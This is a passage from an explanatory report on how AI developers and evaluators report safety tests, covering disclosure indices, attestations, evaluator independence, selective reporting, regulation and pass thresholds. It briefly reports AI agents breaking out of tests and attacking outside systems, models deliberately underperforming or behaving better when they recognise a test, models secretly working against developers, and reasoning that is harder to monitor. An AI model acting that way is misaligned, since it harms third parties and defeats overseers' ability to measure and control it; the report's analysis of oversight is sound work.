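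These reports are now old, and the reviewers had the impression that reporting had improved over time. Repeating the review on the 2026 system cards would show whether reporting has improved in the three weakest areas.

### Transparency and safety indices

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores whole companies rather than individual tests. It awards a point for each of 100 kinds of information that a developer discloses. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The criteria and the companies changed between the two editions, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive.

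Some of the 100 points cover evaluation, such as whether a developer describes its risk tests and whether outsiders could repeat them. Many cover other subjects, such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. A developer could therefore score well overall while reporting its safety tests poorly, so a buyer interested in those tests should look at the individual points.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on safety. Its summer 2025 index found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. That grade also covers subjects such as governance and planning for more advanced AI. The experts can consider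 a test's quality as well as its documentation, but readers can't reproduce their judgements from published fields. The December editions of both indices predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models of summer 2026.

### Withheld and incorrect information

A completeness score that counts filled fields can penalise a developer for being careful, because it treats a detail withheld for good reason, such as a question about making a pathogen, the same as one the developer forgot to include. The STREAM reviewers gave credit for withheld sensitive details if the developer explained why it had withheld them and a third party attested to them. Machine-readable records could support this by having separate entries for "unknown", "not applicable" and "withheld", and by recording the reason for withholding details and the name of whoever has seen them.

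A completed field can also be wrong. When Reuel and colleagues had a language model sort benchmarks by subject using only their names, it put JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade other models' answers, under law. Human reviewers caught that mistake, but other errors are harder to see from the record alone. For example, the contributor enters the evaluator's relation to the developer and could misstate it. Auto-BenchmarkCards checks whether its descriptions are accurate, but not whether they leave out something more important.

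Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will advertise high completeness scores as evidence of good testing, so they don't give grades or pass marks. Checking whether a complete record is also correct requires comparing it with the test itself. For the most dangerous capabilities, this requires access to material that the public can't see.

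## Withholding sensitive details and having the report checked

Anyone writing a safety report has to decide what to leave out. A complete account of a biological test might help someone make a pathogen, and a complete account of a red-teaming exercise would give readers attacks that work. If evaluators publish their test questions, later models may train on them. But readers can't check details that are left out, so they have to trust the writer.

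ISED accepts all three reasons for withholding details but wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default. How long a detail must stay secret depends on the reason. Questions about making weapons stay dangerous, so evaluators may never be able to publish them. ISED suggests that evaluators instead describe how they built and validated the dataset, possibly with made-up examples. An attack method is much less useful to criminals once the developer has fixed the weakness, although it may still work on other models. Questions kept secret only to keep them out of training data are harmless to human readers, so evaluators can publish them when they retire the test.

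Writers can often remove the dangerous part of a passage and keep the rest. McCaslin and colleagues show how to do this with an example question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen's name but leave the list of four things the model has to provide. In the sample answer, they replace the laboratory protocol with a note that four steps, or about 600 words, are missing. They also state that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A biologist can still tell that the task requires a long, detailed plan and not just a fact the model might remember.

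### Who may see which details

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of biological tests into three tiers. The tiers reflect expert discussions and the early thinking of the Forum's member companies.

| Tier | Who may see it | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; general methods; participants' expertise; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; full results on public benchmarks; limitations |
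| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of the results\*; elicitation\* |
| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private test sets |

The asterisks mark fields whose tier can depend on the result. A report should normally name the models tested, for example, but the Forum advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. The developer can share the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

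This is a sensible precaution, but the most dangerous models may end up with the least informative reports. A developer with an alarming result has both safety and commercial reasons to withhold it, and outsiders can't tell which led to the decision. Some of the Forum's experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, which would help readers check reassuring claims but not alarming results. Developers could reduce the problem by assigning each field to a tier before testing and having an outside body confirm the reason for any later move to a more private tier.

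The experts also disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation techniques. Many were in favor, but not enough to put the techniques in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours spent on elicitation and their general approaches, such as giving the model tools. STREAM requires more detail, so a developer that followed the tiers closely would probably lose marks under STREAM unless it used the standard's exception for sensitive details.

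ISED, writing for the measurement network, distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer or owner of the system. An outside evaluator who finds a new jailbreak would describe it to the public only in general terms. The developer would get the working prompt because the developer has to fix the problem, and a government institute might get it too. In the vulnerability profile shown earlier, the public could see that the evaluation covered biological weapons requests from an adaptive attacker, while a government institute also received the failure rate, which was withheld from the public.

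### What an attestation has to contain

Under STREAM (McCaslin et al.), a developer can leave sensitive details out of a model report without penalty. To do so, the developer gives the withheld material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's attestation in the report.

An attestation can replace the missing material only if readers can learn from it what they would have learned from the material. "Independent experts reviewed our evaluation" could describe anything from an afternoon's reading to a complete rerun. The table uses the invented Larkspur 3 test from earlier to show what a useful attestation would contain.

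| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Who signed, and their ties to the developer | A government institute, which received no money from Fennimore |
| Material and model version examined | All 120 questions, the grader's instructions and the logs of all ten main runs, for the 9 March version without refusal training |
| Work done, with dates | From 16 to 20 March 2026, two biologists read every question. The institute also ran the test once and got a score of 51%. |
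| Whether the material supports the published claims | The questions test troubleshooting, as Fennimore claims, but 14 of them are easier than its description suggests. |
| Whether withholding was justified | Yes, because later models could train on the questions |
| What the signatory did not see | Any test runs from before 2 March |
| Who controlled the wording | Fennimore could remove confidential details, but removed none |

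METR has published something similar about a risk report from Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey on how Anthropic used its models. METR tried to mark each of its conclusions that drew on such evidence. It also stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out, so its involvement does not imply approval of the omissions.

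In the original version of its review, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion. METR published both versions, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers have more reason to trust a reviewer's approval if they have seen the same reviewer publish a negative finding.

### Access, time, money and wording

Developers have their own reasons to invite third-party assessments, which Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise. The terms the developer offers determine how much an assessment can confirm.

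An evaluator who can use only the public version of a model may miss abilities that its filters hide. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Evaluators also need some privacy from the developer, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues. If the developer can read the evaluator's questions, it could train the next model to answer them well, and readers would have less reason to trust the result.

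Time for testing is often short. SecureBio reduced the scope of its brief assessment of Astra. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A few days may be enough to run an existing benchmark but leave little time for elicitation.

Evaluators can depend on developers even if they take no fee. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

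Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first members. This would stop any one developer from threatening an evaluator's income. But the Forum belongs to the companies, and a developer could still choose a lenient evaluator. The Gujarat pollution experiment combined central payment with random assignment of auditors, so there is no reason to expect the same improvement from central payment alone.

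Readers need to know whether the developer changed the evaluator's text. METR began its Frontier Risk Report by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Any evaluator could include such a statement, and one whose contract forbids it should disclose that restriction instead.

### Audit Cards, AEF-1 and assurance levels

Three proposals would standardise the information about outside checks. One of them, Audit Cards, was proposed by Staufer and colleagues in 2025. An Audit Card describes the circumstances of an evaluation, covering who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods, the resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. McCaslin and colleagues list computing equipment, access to datasets, audit trails and peer review as examples of its contents. An Audit Card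 would therefore complement a STREAM report, which contains much more about the test itself.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, has set minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Its standard, AEF-1, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and the non-profit research group Transluce have used AEF-1. One of these disclosures made public SecureBio's short time with Astra, so the checklist can reveal poor working conditions even when it can't prevent them.

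In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. Its checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation, but not those who recently did or are about to. During METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, but someone who reads only the checklist would miss them.

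AEF-1 also bars control by the developer under test but doesn't expressly bar control by its rivals, though evaluators must disclose a rival's shareholding in them. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that it does.

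Medical research has simple rules for both problems. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing company discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. AEF-1 could adopt similar rules instead of excluding everyone who has worked in the industry, which would probably go too far. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

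The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside auditing of AI developers, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how thorough an audit is. They run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. Like accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance, the levels would stop developers from presenting a brief review as a full investigation. The levels are still a proposal, but evaluators already publish AEF-1 checklists with their reports.

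| | Audit Cards | AEF-1 | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it standardises | The description of an evaluation's circumstances | Minimum conditions for independence, with disclosures | The depth of an audit |
| Question it helps readers answer | Who did this, and with what access? | Could the developer have influenced the result? | How much deception or error could the audit have missed? |
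| Main weakness | Readers have to judge for themselves whether the circumstances were good enough | Narrow questions about past and future employment and about competitors | Higher levels need access that developers rarely grant |

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company with access similar to its employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator can examine training, internal use and the company's safety practices without waiting for a finished model.

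Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, direct communication with the board, and full editorial control. They also asked for more than one evaluating organisation, with no evaluators having other significant business with the developer. Developers could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

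Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, appears not to meet the condition about other business. According to NPR, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. The companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

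| Assessor | Subject | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publication of results about internal-only models |
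| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't use OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made a similar criticism and added that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. They may hold a grudge, but the published terms support their point about access.

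Apollo's publication terms are more encouraging because they should at least let readers see where information is missing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

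METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much a public report can leave out even when the evaluator has deep access. Anthropic treats this work as separate from its embedding commitment, but METR had similar access. Between 12 August and 29 October, it studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

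Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both concerns are plausible, but commercial secrecy isn't one of ISED's three reasons for withholding, and Anthropic both benefits from the secrecy and decides what to remove. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions allow redactions to protect intellectual property, but only temporarily. Anthropic could meet that condition by setting a date for releasing the evidence.

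The missing evidence matters more because METR's own team had some disagreements and uncertainty. If everyone who saw the evidence had interpreted it the same way, outsiders could more reasonably accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence themselves.

### Selective reporting and how to catch it

A developer can fill in every field of a reporting format and still mislead readers by choosing which results to report. Suppose a developer has said it will consider a model safe if the model scores below 35% on a test of 100 questions about a dangerous skill. The model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, independently each time. On a single run, it has about a 13% chance of scoring below 35% by luck. Over five runs, it has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once. The developer could then call the other four "trial runs" and publish the low score with the correct model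 version, harness, grader and confidence interval.

McCaslin and colleagues note that some developers have reported only results with safeguards on. If Fennimore had done so, readers would have seen Larkspur 3's score of 2% but not the 52% that made a human trial necessary. McCaslin and colleagues also describe two practices companies have used in general capability tests, which they worry could spread to safety tests: testing several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, and comparing their models with competitors' outdated scores.

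Developers can make such choices visible by registering a test plan with an outside body before testing. The plan should list the model versions, the safeguard settings, the number of runs and the result that would change the decision. If the plan includes a test without safeguards and the model report omits it, anyone who compares the two can ask why. The outside body should therefore publish the plan, or at least check the report against it.

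A developer can still run the test privately and register a plan only after seeing the result. An outside evaluator can prevent this by keeping the questions secret until the registered run. ISED considers impartial third parties, including the measurement network's members, well suited to holding private test sets. When the developer wrote the test, readers have to rely on logs.

Complete logs reveal discarded runs, but a developer who omits a run from its report can also omit the log. An outside body could host the testing software and automatically receive a record of every run, including those that crash. If the tests have to stay on the developer's computers, the software could number the runs in sequence and send each number to the outside body when the run starts. The developer would then have to explain any missing number. The developer could still test the model with other software,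 so a reviewer should also be able to question staff and inspect records of computing use.

The most direct check is for someone else to repeat the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that developers give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on a wider range of models and keep the questions private. Readers would get a second result for the developer's model and a fair comparison with its competitors. To check a claim about dangerous capabilities, the outside organisation would also need access to the version of the model without safeguards, which the public can't use.

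Repeating the same test can also reproduce its faults. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and reduce emissions while it lasted. Another laboratory following the same procedure would have got the same clean result. Researchers found the excess pollution by measuring the cars on the road. A language model may also behave better when it recognises a test, even if nobody designed it to. Evaluators who repeat a test of a model's tendencies should therefore change the scenario and make it as close to real use as they can.

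## How regulators use the reports

Outside evaluators mostly see what a developer agrees to show them. A regulator can demand more, but only if a law gives it that power. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report on safety. These laws mostly list the subjects a report must cover, so two developers can comply and still publish results that readers can't compare.

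### What developers have to report, and to whom

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every developer must document its models for the authorities and for companies that build on them. Developers of models classed as posing "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

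Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

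Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they release a model in the EU. In it, they describe the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, much like the deciding result in the Larkspur 3 example. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

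Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests to measure what they claim to measure, apply to conditions outside the test and be repeatable. Evaluators must try as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They must also check whether someone could get around the safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The appendix doesn't prescribe a number of attempts, a grader or a layout for the results.

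California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 calculations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out its main duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its models and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, summarise their safety assessments in the transparency report, and send the office a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 exempts the incident reports and quarterly summaries from the state's public records law.

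New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It shortens the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The reports go to a new office called DIGIT, within the Department of Financial Services, which opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

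Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of whether developers comply.

In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. It also requires audit reports to include the scope, the results with supporting documents, and remedies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought forward some of the deadlines. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the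 register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Two voluntary schemes cover some of the same topics. Since 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI. Every company gets the same questions but answers in prose about its practices, so readers can compare policies more easily than models. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies promised four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press reported that these include an external auditor and a board committee.

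| Scheme | Status | What goes to whom | What the public sees | Format or topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026; signing the Code is voluntary | Model Reports and serious incidents to the AI Office | At most a summary of the Model Report | Detailed topics; a template for incidents only |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Incidents and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Transparency reports and frameworks | Topics |
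| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incidents and internal-use summaries to DIGIT | Transparency reports and frameworks | Topics; four fixed fields for incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, plus independent audits | Safety frameworks | Topics similar to California's |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026, in preparation | Auditors register with the state | A register of auditors | Required contents for audit reports |
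| OECD framework for the Hiroshima Process | Voluntary, since 2025 | Questionnaire to the OECD | The answers | Fixed questions, free answers |
| White House accord | Voluntary, since September 2026 | Controls and audits at the signatory companies | No fixed public report | Topics |

The American rules may soon change again. On 16 November, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, whose recommendations from state agencies and outside experts include compulsory standards and independent testing, a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, and a power to order dangerous models shut down. None of this is binding unless the legislature approves it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

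### Is the report complete?

An official can check a New York transparency report against the law in a few minutes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the seven items every report needs: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages, the kinds of output it can produce, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer with revenue below $500 million could provide all seven without mentioning any safety tests.

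Larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of third parties, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that developers can comply by including this information in a model card. A two-sentence summary and a forty-page account of the same test could both meet this requirement.

Regulators will therefore need a second, longer checklist to find out whether a report is useful. For chemical and biological tests, they could use STREAM and calculate the share of applicable criteria that each report meets. For the frameworks, they could start from the 65 criteria that *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used to assess twelve companies' frameworks. These criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and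 how it assigns responsibility for them. The criteria are sensibly weighted, since omitting a rule for when to stop a release matters more than omitting a job title.

A developer could refuse to provide more than the legal minimum. DIGIT may be able to ask for more detail through regulations, since the RAISE Act has a section on rulemaking. Even without new rules, it could publish its longer checklist and each developer's score, which would at least make it embarrassing to submit a report with little detail.

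Officials should also distinguish redacted information from missing information. New York lets developers redact a published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. An unexplained gap could mean the developer never ran the test.

### Comparing models and developers

A regulator that receives reports on every new model can look for trends that a reader of one report would miss. It can check whether a developer has changed its grader, dropped a test its latest model did badly on, or raised a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it. Comparing developers is harder because they may score the same behaviour differently.

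*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task if willing. This is cautious, but another developer may count refusals as failures.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if the evaluator leaves them out. A regulator that compared the 70% with a competitor's 50% could easily conclude that the more cautious developer had the more dangerous model. To avoid this, the regulator should ask every developer for the three counts and calculate the scores itself.

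Some differences come from developers' judgements, so recalculating the results cannot remove them. According to the same card, Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying good behaviour, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Martino Lena argues that the Code lets developers decide which of these choices to disclose and how fully to justify them. She proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the points where developers must make such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would then explain what they decided at each point, and the office could see which of them regularly made unusual choices.

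Her proposal would make choices easier to find and challenge, but officials would still need some limits of their own to judge which choice was right. If every developer released models whose reasoning was hard to monitor, for instance, no company would stand out on the list.

American states also have to compare reports, but frontier developers will send confidential summaries to California and New York separately, and neither state may see what the other has received. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing the summaries securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

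### Asking for missing evidence

When a report leaves an important question open, the regulator can ask for the underlying evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more isn't enough to settle such questions, because many of the details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret.

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, identify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. An official can, for example, ask for the number of discarded test runs.

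The office used this power on 29 August 2026, less than a month after getting it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first went to companies the Commission did not name, and concerned security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

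In October, the Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations' systems. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had reported the attack to the AI Office, which found the account insufficient (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The case shows why officials need the power to request more information after the first report. As of the October coverage, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty (Hardwareluxx, *Hugging-Face-Hack*).

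If developers have no clear duty to report, regulators may not know what to ask about. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

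The new American laws might not have helped much. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met this definition. The EU definition of a serious incident is disputed. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses needs a broader definition, perhaps covering any case where a model gains access to a system outside its test.

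### Running or ordering a test

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also appoint independent experts and demand access to the model. These powers make its requests for information more effective, because a developer that answers poorly may have its model tested by the Commission anyway.

New York is building its own capacity to evaluate advanced systems through a new centre at Binghamton University, which will also help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The Paypers reports that the initiative has $55 million in donations and capital. It isn't yet clear how much access the centre will have to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards.

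SB 53 gives California no power to order a test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for providing no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Enforcement would have to begin with press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's suspicions. The November recommendations would fill this gap by requiring independent testing and having auditors give the state their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts also want the state to consider assigning auditors to developers, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

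A regulator's test should answer a question that the developer's report did not. If Fennimore Labs reported that Larkspur 3 scored 2% on dangerous biology questions with its safeguards on, a second test of the same version would probably produce a similar score. The regulator would learn more by testing the version without refusal training, or by giving skilled attackers two weeks to break the safeguards.

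### The trap in a numerical threshold

A regulator may want a simple rule, such as requiring that fewer than 5% of a model's answers in a standard test be harmful. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 3 of 100 test requests. The observed rate is 3%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 1.0% to 8.5%. The true rate could be above 5%, so the test does not show that the model complies.

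If the developer tests 1,000 requests and gets 30 harmful answers, the observed rate is still 3%, but the interval is now about 2.1% to 4.3%. This result does show compliance, as long as the requests are a fair sample and the grader is accurate.

The rule therefore has to say whether the observed rate or the upper end of the interval must be below 5%. The choice matters a lot in a small test.

| | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
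|---|---|---|
| Most failures allowed if the observed rate must be below 5% | 4 | 49 |
| Chance that a model with a true rate of 7% passes this rule | 16% | Under 1% |
| Most failures allowed if the upper end must be below 5% | 0 | 36 |
| Chance that a model with a true rate of 3% passes this rule | 5% | 88% |

With 100 requests, the lenient rule lets a model that breaks the limit pass about one time in six. A developer could also improve its chances by testing several slightly different versions. The strict rule prevents most of these wrong passes, but it would fail a model with a true rate of 3% about 95% of the time. With 1,000 requests, both rules work reasonably well. A regulator should therefore set a minimum number of requests and use the upper end of the interval.

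A developer may fail to show compliance without having broken the rule. If a model fails 3 times in 100 trials, its true failure rate might be 2% or 7%, so the regulator should order a larger test before it considers a penalty.

The rule also has to specify everything else that can change the rate, including the number of attempts, the kinds of harm, the attacks, the safeguards and the method for checking the grader. Even then, a limit of 5% may be far too high for help with biological weapons and lower than necessary for mildly offensive jokes.

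### Acting on the result

The AI Office can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The American penalties are much smaller. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue. Bad publicity from a case would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

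The state penalties also apply mainly to reporting failures and broken promises. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists missing documents, certain misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own framework. A developer that accurately reported a dangerous result, and had never promised to stop at one, might not violate these provisions. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A promise to "take appropriate measures" is probably too vague for anyone to prove it was broken, unlike a promise to delay any model that scores above 40% on a named test.

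Officials can reduce this incentive by comparing frameworks and criticising the vague ones. California's experts propose a more direct solution, in which the state sets basic standards that every large developer has to meet. They also want the state to be able to halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Because a mistaken order could cut off many businesses that depend on the model, the proposal requires officials to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the danger.

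General laws may also apply. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. If the case goes ahead, the company's reports could become evidence of what it knew about the risks, and its lawyers may then want future reports to disclose less. Regulators can partly counter this by penalising omissions as well as false statements.

### Models used only inside the company

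Developers use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Internally, a model might help write the company's software, run experiments or work on its successor, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) mentions that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A report published at release comes too late to reveal the risks during those weeks.

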